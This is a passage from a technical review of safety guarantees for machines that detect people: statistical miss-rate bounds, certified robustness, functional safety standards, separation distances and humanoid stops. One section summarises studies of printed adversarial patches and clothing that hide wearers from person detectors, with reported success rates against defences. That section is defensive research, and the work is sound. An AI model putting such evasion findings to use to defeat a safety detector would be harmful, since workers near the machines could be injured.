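A worker who stands in view for ten seconds appears in 100 frames at ten frames per second. Suppose a held-out set contains 30,000 frames from 300 such visits, and the detector misses nobody. If the frames were independent, this result would support an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the miss rate. But if the detector always detects or misses a worker for the whole visit, the set contains only 300 independent cases, and the bound rises to one in 100. Tong and colleagues name this need for independent data as a limitation of their procedure.

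Splitting the data randomly can put near-identical frames in both halves, so a threshold can seem to work on new images when it has only worked on near-copies of the images used to set it. Taylor and colleagues kept near-duplicates together when they split their data. Sandireddy did not do this with the fire images, and noticed that two of the missed images were near-duplicates of each other.

Treating each visit as a single case avoids both problems. The engineer gives each visit the highest score the person received in any frame before the arm would have to brake, and applies the formula to those scores. The bound then limits the share of visits in which the detector misses the person until it is too late to brake. This share is also easier to convert into failures per hour. But visits are not fully independent if the same ten employees make all of them, and an outside technician in different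 clothes may score lower than any of the ten.

The average miss rate can also stay within its limit while the detector misses many people in one group. Suppose 98% of the people in view are standing and 2% are crouching, and the detector misses 0.1% of those standing but 40% of those crouching. The overall miss rate is 0.9%, within a limit of 1%. Sandireddy found a milder version of this with a 5% limit on missed images. The two detectors missed less than 1% of images with both fire and smoke but more than 8% of images with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire.

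The engineer can calculate a separate threshold for each group. If the machine can't distinguish the groups during operation, it can use the lowest threshold for everyone, since lowering a threshold never adds misses. Each group needs its own held-out set. If a set has 30,000 people, 600 of them crouching, zero misses supports an upper bound of 0.01% on the overall miss rate but only 0.5% for people who crouch.

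No threshold helps with people whom the detector never scores. The worst misses in Sandireddy's study had a score of 0.00 because the detector drew no box. The proof of conformal risk control requires the loss to be within the limit at the most cautious setting. A list of boxes may fail this condition, since even the full list can leave someone out, but a rule for when to stop can always meet it, because its most cautious setting is to stop on every image. If too many held-out people have a score of zero, the formula selects that setting and the robot never moves.

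### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when conditions in use differ from those in the held-out data. Fog can cause such a difference for hours, and new lighting or uniforms in a warehouse can cause one permanently. Researchers have proposed several ways to adjust the threshold, but each needs information that the machine may not have.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give held-out images more weight if they resemble the new conditions. If night images are twice as common in the future as in the held-out set, each counts twice. The bound still holds if the weights are right and images that look the same would still have the same correct labels. But weights can't replace missing data. Suppose all future images are taken at night. If no held-out images show night scenes, there are none to weight. If only 100 of 10,000 do, the other 9,900 get a weight of zero, and the remaining 100 support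 a limit of about 1%.

They also prove a bound that holds under any change. It adds a penalty for the difference between future data and each held-out image, measured as the largest gap in the probability of any event under their two sources. The penalty is summed over the whole held-out set, so with 9,999 images, an average difference of one in 100 million doubles a limit of one in 10,000. For the small miss rates that matter with people, the bound is therefore useful only if almost nothing has changed.

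*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives less weight to held-out cases that are probably unlike the next one, such as older ones. Taylor and colleagues report that this lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a limit of 20%, in simulated data with sudden changes. In practice, however, nobody knows how much such differences weaken the guarantee, so the weights are educated guesses. The method was not tested on object detectors.

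Separate thresholds for each condition avoid that unknown penalty, as long as the machine can identify which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera image alone, but their software could not reliably distinguish fog from other weather. A warehouse robot could get some of this information from other sources, such as a light meter or a maintenance schedule. In a condition with no held-out images, the robot would have no valid threshold and would have to stop.

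Updating the threshold during operation is even harder because it requires information about the machine's own misses, and, as Taylor and colleagues point out, a miss leaves no trace at run time. Without a second sensor or a human to check the images, a palletiser could not detect a miss until one ended in contact with a person.

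## Guarantees when someone tries to hide a person from the detector

A bound from a held-out set limits the overall miss rate, but some images of people may still score near zero. If one ordinary image in 100,000 scores that low, the detector can still meet a limit of one miss in 10,000. But someone who finds such an image and can reproduce it, for instance as a print on a jacket, can make the detector miss the wearer every day. The bound no longer applies because images picked for making the detector fail are not exchangeable with the held-out set.

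Few workers would want to hide from a palletiser, and an attack on a road vehicle or a security camera is more plausible. But a guarantee against every small change to an image also covers unintended changes, such as sensor noise.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that finding an altered image that fools a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Training such a network so that no altered image fools it is in a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder still, even if the network has to withstand alterations to only one image. These are worst-case results, so a particular detector may be easier to protect, but they fit the field's history, in which new attacks have routinely broken new defences.

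### Printed patterns against person detectors

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits Thys and colleagues (2019) with the first printable patch that hid people from a detector. Later groups covered whole outfits with patterns, which hide the wearer from more angles.

The early patches are now unreliable. In tests reported in *VFACamou* (2026), an early patch method succeeded 48% of the time against the detector YOLOv8, but 3% against Faster R-CNN and 0.1% against YOLOv9. The paper's own clothing pattern succeeded 66% of the time against YOLOv8, 93% against Faster R-CNN and 56% against YOLOv9.

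Li and colleagues used Faster R-CNN as the detector and measured average precision for people. They added all the patterns to the images by computer and designed each attack with full knowledge of the defence.

| Images | No defence | Best earlier defence | Li and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no pattern | 96.2% | | 95.4% |
| Photographs, patch on each person | 37.3% | 64.4% | 77.6% |
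| Rendered people, no pattern | 86.4% | | 92.5% |
| Rendered people, patterned clothing | 0.2% | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| Rendered people, camouflage-style clothing | 0.3% | 39.6% | 56.4% |

The defence trains the detector on images that contain attacks. It works much worse on some other detectors, such as DN-DETR, whose average precision against the patterned clothing was only 16.8%.

Printed clothes can also hide real people from a detector. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people turning around in a printed shirt and trousers. Faster R-CNN missed them in 96% of the images without a defence and in more than 64% with each of nine defences. The test counted only boxes that scored above 0.5. A lower threshold might have found the wearers more often, but probably not by much, because in the computer-rendered tests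 a similar pattern cut average precision, which combines results across many thresholds, from 88.5% to 0.03%.

Attackers do much worse if they don't design the pattern for a person detector. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested newer detectors against patches made to fool image classifiers. The patches lowered YOLOv11's score across all object classes only from 45.7 to 41.5, although adding ordinary image noise lowered it to 25.5.

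Defences also look better when the attacker does not know about them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested patches on 11 detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Mean average precision for people was 31% without a defence and 77% with the best one, but many of the defences failed against attacks designed to get past them.

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) alternated for five rounds between designing new patches against YOLOv10 and retraining it on them. With one new patch per round, patches on about half the people lowered average precision by an average of 0.10 more than plain grey squares of the same size did. It helped to retrain on all the earlier patches as well, but Bayer and colleagues concluded that such training is not sufficient by itself.

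### Protecting only the "person" decision

A certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size, called the radius, can alter the network's decision on a given image. Most certificates protect every label equally. A certificate for a palletiser mainly needs to rule out small changes that make the network label a person as a carton. If a small change makes it label a carton as a person, the arm only stops, although a saboteur could use that to halt the line.

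*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network designed for this one-sided problem. The network computes a score *g*(*x*) for an image *x* and reports a person if the score is above zero. Forbidding negative weights between the later layers keeps *g* convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl.

A convex function never falls below its tangent. If someone changes the image by δ, then

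*g*(*x* + δ) ≥ *g*(*x*) + ∇*g*(*x*) · δ,

where the gradient ∇*g*(*x*) lists how fast the score rises with each pixel. The most harmful change of a given size points directly against the gradient. It lowers the right-hand side by the size of the change times the length of the gradient. The score therefore stays above zero for every change smaller than

*r* = *g*(*x*) / ‖∇*g*(*x*)‖.

Suppose an image has two pixels, *a* and *b*, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the score is *a*² + *b*² − 0.25. At *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the score is 0.75, so the network reports a person. The gradient is (2*a*, 2*b*) = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so the certified radius is 0.75/2 = 0.375. This radius is valid but smaller than necessary, since the nearest image that the network would call an object is 0.5 away.

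The same argument gives no radius for objects. At *a* = *b* = 0, the score is −0.25 and the tangent is flat, so the score can't fall below −0.25, but the tangent doesn't limit how far it can rise. An input change of just over 0.5 is enough to make the detector classify the object as a person.

Lowering the decision threshold enlarges the protected region. If the engineer adds 0.1 to every score, the radius for the person in the example grows to 0.85/2 = 0.425, but the network also mistakes more objects for people.

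Some data need a more flexible boundary than a convex function can produce. Pfrommer and colleagues' method can therefore transform the image first, for example by adding a copy that records how far each pixel is from the average. The radius formula then also divides by the largest factor by which this transformation can stretch a change to the image.

They tested the network on handwritten threes and eights, images of shirts and T-shirts, small photographs of cats and dogs, and malware files displayed as images, which the network had to sort by type. They set each threshold so that the network was equally accurate on both classes. When they measured a change as the sum of the changes to all pixels, the radii were similar to or larger than those of every competing method on all four data sets. On the malware images, they were about 100 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, a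 method based on random noise. When they measured a change as ordinary distance, as in the two-pixel example, the radii were generally slightly smaller than those from the best-known form of randomised smoothing.

Calculating a radius for a cat or dog image took about 0.002 seconds, compared with nearly six seconds for randomised smoothing. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that some convex network could label all the cat and dog training images correctly, even without the extra transformation. But the one they trained that way labelled only 73.4% of the training images and 57.3% of new images correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Adding the transformation improved accuracy but generally shrank the radii.

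### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and chooses the label that most copies receive. A small change to the image can shift only a limited share of the votes, so a clear lead guarantees the result. The radius is

*r* = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)],

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is the winner's share of the votes and *p*₂ is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations.

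*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) redefines *p*₂ as the share of the most common label among the costly confusions listed in a table. Suppose that with σ = 0.5, 60% of the copies of a worker's image get the label "person", 30% "forklift" and 2% "carton". If the arm also stops for forklifts, only "carton" is dangerous. With the same network and votes, the standard radius is 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.52) = 0.19, and the radius for the costly confusion is 0.25 × (0.25 + 2.05) = 0.58. Because the votes are only a sample, the system uses cautious estimates of the shares, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

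Xin and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge these radii. The table shows the share of test images certified against costly errors for changes of up to 0.5. The first two results columns show the best of several methods, and "reweighting" means using loss weights.

| Costly error | Costs ignored | Reweighting | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat given any other label | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
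| Cat labelled as dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Petrol pump given any other label | 64.6% | 73.3% | 81.1% |
| Malignant skin lesion labelled as benign | 21.1% | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| Street sign given any other label | 70.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| Traffic light given any other label | 67.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% |

The gain over reweighting is largest when only one specific confusion is costly. The last two rows are weak evidence either way, because the standard test set has 50 images per class and the differences are only three images and one image. Xin and colleagues also tried only weights between 1 and 2, and chose them partly to preserve overall accuracy, so the comparison provides little evidence of how reweighting would perform at a cost ratio in the thousands.

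Part of the improvement comes from trading one kind of error for another. When every error on a cat was costly, the new training gave an error rate of 11.1% on unaltered cat images, compared with 40.1% for a similar method that ignored costs. The share of dogs labelled as cats was also higher, at 44.3% compared with 13.6%. Overall accuracy did not suffer, but a palletiser with a similar trade-off would mistake many more cartons for people and stop.

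### From small changes to printed clothing

A radius of 0.5 is tiny. In a colour image with values from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes the image by √3, or about 1.7. A printed shirt can change thousands of pixels, so a certificate with this radius does not cover the clothing that fooled the detectors.

The certificates also have a limitation during operation. They show that a correctly labelled image of a person keeps its label after a small change. But if the network labels a camera image "carton", the machine has no means of detecting whether that image was altered from one that showed a person and had no certificate.

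Marro and Lombardi propose checking each image as it arrives by running an attack on it. Suppose someone has altered an image of a person by less than the permitted amount to get the label "carton". The original image is then within that amount of the altered one, so an exhaustive search will find a nearby image labelled "person", and the machine can stop. An exhaustive search may take too long on a large network. On small networks, a combination of seven faster attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest image with a different label by 2 to 5% on average, but an overestimate can cause the check to miss an altered image.

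The one-sided methods classify whole images, but a robot also has to locate people. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certify networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They build the network so that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the image. They use this limit to calculate how large a change each pixel's label can withstand, then count how many labels an attacker could flip by targeting the weakest first.

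Suppose 1,000 pixels show a worker, and each label withstands a change of 0.05. The squares of these amounts add up, so a total change of 0.5 can flip at most 0.5²/0.05² = 100 labels. At least 900 pixels are still labelled "person", so a robot that stops for any group of 500 such pixels will stop. Massena and colleagues can bound the share of missed pixels in the same way. Their method takes less than a tenth of a second for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, but it still covers only small total changes.

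Other certificates hold for any change within a limited area, which is closer to what a printed patch does. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which covers different parts of the image in turn and runs an ordinary detector on each version. If one version hides the whole patch, the detector can find the person from what remains. ObjectSeeker could certify 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than earlier methods, and lost only about 1% of its performance on images without patches.

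As Zheng and colleagues point out, the proof requires a limit on the number and size of patches, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches. In their test with one patch per scene, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision for people from 32% to 69%, while the best defence without a proof reached 87%. That defence may fail against an attack designed for it, whereas ObjectSeeker's certificates hold against any patch within the limits. If patterned clothing covers most of the body, hiding the pattern leaves little of the person for the detector to find.

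None of the one-sided certificates protects a person whom the network mislabels even in the unaltered image. An engineer can include such people in a statistical bound by counting a held-out person as found only if the network labels them correctly and certifies that label against changes of the expected size. The usual formula then limits misses even if someone alters every future image by up to that amount, provided the attacker does not also choose who walks into view. The bound is much higher as a result. In the most favourable row of the table, 7.6% of the images had no certificate, so the bound could not be much below 7.6%, whereas a palletiser may need a limit of one in 10,000.

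*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends patch certificates to some images that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch. Its method, HiCert, guarantees a warning whenever someone adds a harmful patch to a certified image, and a robot could stop when warned. The guarantee does not cover a worker whom the network labels as a carton when there is no patch.

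## How safety engineering keeps machines away from people

A light curtain is a row of parallel light beams across an opening in a machine's enclosure. If anything breaks a beam, the machine stops. The curtain responds to a worker and a carton in the same way, so it cannot mistake one for the other. Factories relied on such devices long before neural networks could detect people. Functional safety, the discipline behind them, limits how often protective equipment may fail to stop the machine, even if that causes needless stops.

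### From a hazard to a failure rate

Engineers start with a risk assessment, which lists the ways a machine could hurt someone. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* points out that each assessment applies to one installation. It compares three ways to automate tightening fasteners on an aircraft fuselage, each with different hazards. One is a conventional setup in which people and the robot don't collaborate, another uses fixed sensors to keep them apart, and the third gives an autonomous robot a safety zone that changes as it works.

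Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls, the engineer asks how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. The answers determine the required performance level, from a to e. A palletiser can kill, and a worker may have no time to escape, so its protective stop needs level d if people seldom come within reach and level e if they often do. IEC 61508 and its machinery version, IEC 62061, use safety integrity levels (SILs) instead.

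| Performance level | Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| a | None | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 hours |
| b | 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
| c | 1 | Fewer than 3 in 1 million hours |
| d | 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| e | 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |

A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the machine from stopping when someone needs it to. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation by the manufacturer Siemens for an emergency stop at level e. The button and its wiring contribute 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the controller 5.0, and the two contactors, the switches that cut the power, 1.45. Together they fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours. A detector that misses someone about once in 8,000 hours, as in the earlier example, would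 fail about 17,000 times as often.

Engineers calculate an emergency stop's failure rate from how long each part normally lasts and how the parts check each other, rather than by testing it for 136 million hours. If one contactor sticks, the other can still cut the power, and the controller's checks catch at least 99% of the contactors' dangerous failures. The calculation also has to allow for a single cause that disables both contactors at once. This method is poorly suited to neural networks, because two copies of one network would miss the same worker and a network's output doesn't show that it has just missed someone.

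Engineers also design the machine to stop whenever there is any doubt that it is safe to move. The arm moves only while it keeps receiving a signal that the light curtain is clear, so a cut cable or a late message stops it just as a person in the opening would. The standards cap dangerous failures but not needless stops, much as Neyman–Pearson classification caps only misses.

A light curtain detects people only as they cross it, so after a stop the machine must stay still until someone who knows that nobody is inside resets it by hand. At the food factory in Goseong, the person who restarted the pallet-loading machine had not noticed a man still inside.

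### How far away is far enough?

A robot without a fence can keep its distance from people by a method the standards call speed and separation monitoring. ISO first set out the method for industrial robots in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (February 2025) announced that the revised ISO 10218 had incorporated the specification's requirements. The distance calculation is now in a binding annex of Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

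The industry is still moving to the revised standard. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) expected ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027. She led the committee behind the revision and works for Universal Robots, a robot manufacturer. The old Part 1 required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20, so she says every manufacturer has gaps to close.

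Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for the protective distance:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the standard assumption for walking speed, while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

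| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| *S*ᵣ | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ | Uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
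| *S*ₚ | Protective distance | 1.19 m |

Dividing the braking term by two is based on the assumption that the robot brakes steadily, which Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) also assume in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. If the robot kept most of its speed until the last moment, it would need up to 0.15 metres more. The intrusion allowance depends on how small an object the sensor can detect. For a light curtain that detects anything at least *d* millimetres thick, the allowance is 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, so 0.2 metres corresponds to a *d* of 39.

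The person's movement makes up more than half of the distance. Someone running at 2.5 metres per second would need 1.55 metres instead of 1.19, so the guarantee does not fully cover people who run. A slower sensor also increases the distance, by 0.26 metres for each additional tenth of a second of reaction time, because both the person and the robot keep moving.

A robot can also use the formula to find the highest speed at which it may approach a person at a given distance, as Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025) do in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*. With the braking strength from the example, the speed limits are as follows:

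| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 2.22 m | 2 m/s |
| 1.19 m | 1 m/s |
| 0.79 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.46 m | 0 |

The robot can therefore slow down gradually as someone approaches, but it must have stopped by the time they are 46 centimetres away. The calculation is the same for any approaching object, but it holds only if the sensor detects the object and the brakes work as well as they did when the engineer measured them.

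### Letting pallets through

Pallets have to enter and leave a palletiser's cell through openings that a person could also use. A protective device that stops the machine whenever anything passes through would also stop it for pallets. The established solution is muting, in which the control system automatically suspends the light curtain for as long as a pallet needs to pass. ISO 10218-2 has a separate clause on muting.

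Cells that receive pallets often have two additional light beams that cross just behind the curtain, on the machine's side. In front of the curtain, the beams are far enough apart that a pallet can interrupt both before reaching it, but a person walking in normally cannot. If both beams break within a short time of each other, the controller mutes the curtain. It can also require the conveyor to be running, and it ends the muting after a set time. If any condition fails, the curtain stays active and the machine stops.

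Muting is a simple classifier that protects people by default. It switches the curtain off only on positive evidence of a pallet and otherwise treats whatever arrives as a person. Someone can still get in while the curtain is off by riding on a pallet or squeezing in beside one. To prevent squeezing in, engineers keep the gaps beside the pallet too narrow for a person.

Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed a similar exception for separation monitoring. Driverless vehicles often pass close to robots, and the robots slow down for them as they would for a person. The proposed system uses a small thermal camera to detect body heat. If the warmest point in view exceeds 24 °C, the robot keeps the full protective distance. Otherwise, the system treats the object as a machine and drops the term *S*ₕ. In the example above, dropping the term would reduce the distance from 1.19 metres to 0.55.

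Two cameras were tested with one person in a room at about 22 °C. The camera with a narrow field of view distinguished the person from the background at every distance up to four metres. When the person was more than two metres away, the camera with a wide field of view could not distinguish the occupied room from an empty one, because each pixel averaged the temperatures of the face and the cooler wall behind it.

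Mistaking a hot motor for a person would only cause a needless slowdown, as Himmelsbach and colleagues note. The opposite error is more serious, because someone whose face is turned away or covered may look cold, and the robot would then keep its speed until they were about half a metre away. The system reverses the default used in muting, since it needs positive evidence of a person and treats everything else as a vehicle. It also makes the protective distance depend on a label again.

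### What needless stops cost

How much caution slows a machine depends on how often people pass. In a laboratory test reported in *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla, 2025), a robot arm completed six cycles while a person spent 30 seconds in the camera's view. The arm worked at 61.8% of its undisturbed rate when it stopped for any sighting, and at 66.7% when it stopped only for a person in the central zone and slowed down for one at the side.

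Both versions avoided 98% of collisions and used the same learned detector, with a threshold of 0.65 for "person". Choosing when to stop cannot protect a person whose score falls below that threshold. If the scores were calibrated, the threshold would imply a cost ratio of 0.54, meaning that a collision counts as about half as bad as a needless stop.

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) compared four neural networks with an industrial laser scanner. A robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. The task took 35.1 seconds when the robot always moved at the lowest safe speed, 27.0 seconds with the scanner and 22.8 seconds with the best network.

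That network distinguished parts of the body, which let the robot apply a different limit to each. Contact at up to 200 millimetres per second was acceptable for a thigh, but only 50 for the head. Mistaking a head for a thigh could therefore allow the robot to move at four times the safe speed. The network was also slow. Up to 0.81 seconds passed between capturing an image and slowing the robot, enough time for a person to walk 1.3 metres.

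The experiment involved one person and one task, with ten repetitions per method. In separate accuracy tests, at least one network failed to detect the person in some poses. Bricher and Müller describe the work as a feasibility study, not a safety system, so the time saved came from replacing a safety-rated sensor with an unrated one.

Rerouting a robot arm around people can recover some of the time lost to safety rules without relying on a network for protection. Tonola and colleagues' software does this so that the rules slow the arm less often, and they report efficiency gains of up to 60%. The rules still apply to the new path, so a poor route wastes time but does not reduce safety.

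Bajrami and colleagues used a learned camera system only to advise on the size of the protective field, the area where a laser scanner stops the robot if someone enters. A larger field lets the robot move faster, but passers-by trigger it more often. The system recorded where people walked over several shifts, replayed their movements against each permissible field and counted how often the robot would have stopped. It then recommended the field that would lose the least time.

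In one factory cell, the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across two cells. However, confidentiality agreements kept most of the data unpublished, and the study had no comparison cell to rule out other causes. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, and every candidate field had to satisfy the distance formula at its own speed. A camera error could therefore make a recommendation less useful but could not remove the protection.

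Bajrami and colleagues found no customers beyond the two companies in the trial. Changing an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment, and many firms apparently preferred to accept needless stops. The researchers cite a survey of German system integrators in which 75% said safety standards limited what collaborative robots could do, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation.

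### A learned distance monitor on a production line

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, used a neural network to determine when to stop the robot. The two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables on a production line for electric motors. It worked without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and completed 108 motors, while workers came to load parts and collect finished motors.

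A laser sensor in the corner of the station measured the surroundings in three dimensions. Ten times a second, the network estimated which five-centimetre cubes of space contained something that was not part of the robot. The robot stopped if more than 0.1% of the stop zone was occupied. It slowed to 70% of its normal speed if the network detected something only in the surrounding zone, which extended 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table.

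Kim and colleagues replayed sensor data from the production of ten motors to estimate how much time these interventions would add. The learned monitor added 9% to production time. A simpler rule, which stopped the robot for any laser reflection within 20 centimetres of the table, added 23%. Both estimates come from the same short recording, so they may not hold for a busier line.

The network does not need to recognise people, but it must distinguish unexpected objects from the robot's own cables and tools. Kim and colleagues trained it largely in simulation, using moving boxes of random size to represent workers. The simulation-trained network raised too many false alarms in the factory, so they added just over seven minutes of real sensor data, recorded with nobody present and labelled as entirely free of obstacles. This data can teach the network to raise fewer false alarms, but it contains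 no examples of real people to detect.

The thresholds are also only slightly asymmetric. The network counts a cube as occupied if its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, which weighs the two errors equally. Based on the published dimensions, the stop zone contains about 8,900 cubes, so a hand has to register in nine of them before the robot stops.

A worker visited the station every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 20 to 25 times during the run. Even if the monitor detected the worker every time, 25 visits could only support an upper bound of about 11% on its miss rate. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

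They did add other protection. The arms stop when they detect a collision, and at the reduced speed their energy stayed below the limits for contact with hands, arms and chest, but was 2.7 times the limit for the face. Kim and colleagues consider contact with the face unlikely because the tools work 90 to 120 centimetres above the floor, but someone bending down to look at a motor could put their face at that height. Slowing to 43% instead of 70% would meet the face limit too, and would protect a worker in the outer zone as long as the network detected them.

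### Rules for learned components

Performance levels fit learned components badly because a network can miss a person even when the processor works and the software runs as written. A failure rate calculated from worn contacts and faulty chips leaves out such errors, so a low rate doesn't show that they are rare.

Carmakers have a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from a system that works as its designers intended but cannot cope with a situation. Developers have to look for such situations, including ones they did not anticipate, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this approach to AI in road vehicles and calls for a safety argument that covers the training data, the tests and monitoring after release. Neither document was written for factory robots.

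ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI and functional safety in all industries and sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra tests or a conventional safety function that supervises the AI. Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, is based on the same kind of supervision. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The report offers guidance but no requirements, which ISO and IEC planned to add in its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series.

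None of the three published documents gives a formula for converting a detector's miss rate on test images into a performance level. An engineer who wants to use a network in a safety function still has to argue that the test images represent the workplace and that misses don't come in long runs.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. This clearly covers a system that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a network whose parameters stay fixed after training, as they do in most detectors. The answer matters to manufacturers because they can assess many other machines themselves.

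The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. For a palletiser, an engineer can meet part of that requirement with fixed limits on the arm's reach, which apply regardless of the network's output. Those limits do not protect a worker inside the permitted space.

### When standing still is dangerous

All these methods assume that the machine can quickly reach a safe state, which for most machines is a standstill. The San Francisco robotaxi stopped on top of a woman and then made things worse by moving, but staying put would not have freed her either. Similarly, stopping a robot arm that has pinned someone against a conveyor belt leaves the person trapped. ISO 10218-2 therefore includes a clause on how to move a robot without drive power.

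Walking robots pose a more basic problem, because they need power to stay upright. A conventional emergency stop would cut that power, and the robot would fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied this problem with a Unitree G1, a humanoid that carried small cubes between two workstations in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across its open side.

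Ding and colleagues therefore built the cell without contactors. When someone broke the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop walking and stay balanced. The robot was also meant to do this if the connection failed. They tested this by interrupting the connection in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped and stood stably in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

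The standards distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, Category 1 stops the machine before cutting the power, and Category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to Category 1, but it seems closer to Category 2 because the robot needs power to remain standing. An arm that has lost power needs only its brakes to stay safe, whereas a humanoid needs its balancing software, sensors and motors to all keep working.

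Stopping also takes longer. The robot needed between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill after it received the command. Ding and colleagues reason that this time should depend on the robot's gait, because it can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground but usually has to finish a step before it can stand still. They did not measure stopping time separately for each phase of a step, so this explanation rests on mechanics rather than their data.

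The estimated worst-case total response time is about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. With the fastest stop, the person would cover about 0.7 metres. The engineer has to plan for the slowest stop, because stopping time depends on which foot the robot is standing on when someone walks in, and nobody can choose that. The robot may also be walking towards the light curtain, which increases the distance needed.

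Stopping faster reduces the risk to a person in the path of a robot arm with good brakes, but it may not help with a humanoid, because an abrupt stop can topple it. The humanoid becomes less likely to walk into someone but more likely to fall on them. The cost table for the palletiser, in which a needless stop loses a few seconds, therefore doesn't apply to a humanoid, since a false alarm could also injure someone.

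The light curtain and safety controller can still meet the usual standards, and engineers can calculate how often they fail. No such calculation exists for what happens after the command reaches the robot, where balancing software replaces the contactors. The software's failure rate is unknown, and it runs on an ordinary computer that is not rated for safety. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the whole system reaches level e.

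ISO 10218-2 does not fill this gap because it excludes hazards from mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). Ding and colleagues found no dedicated standard for industrial humanoids. For now, they advise limiting the robot's walking speed to what it can recover from and physically protecting people from a fall. They also cite a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely from its current position and triggers the stop while it still can. The monitor may prevent some falls, but its prediction is another network's estimate, with no rated probability of failure.

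## Architectures that do not depend on the label

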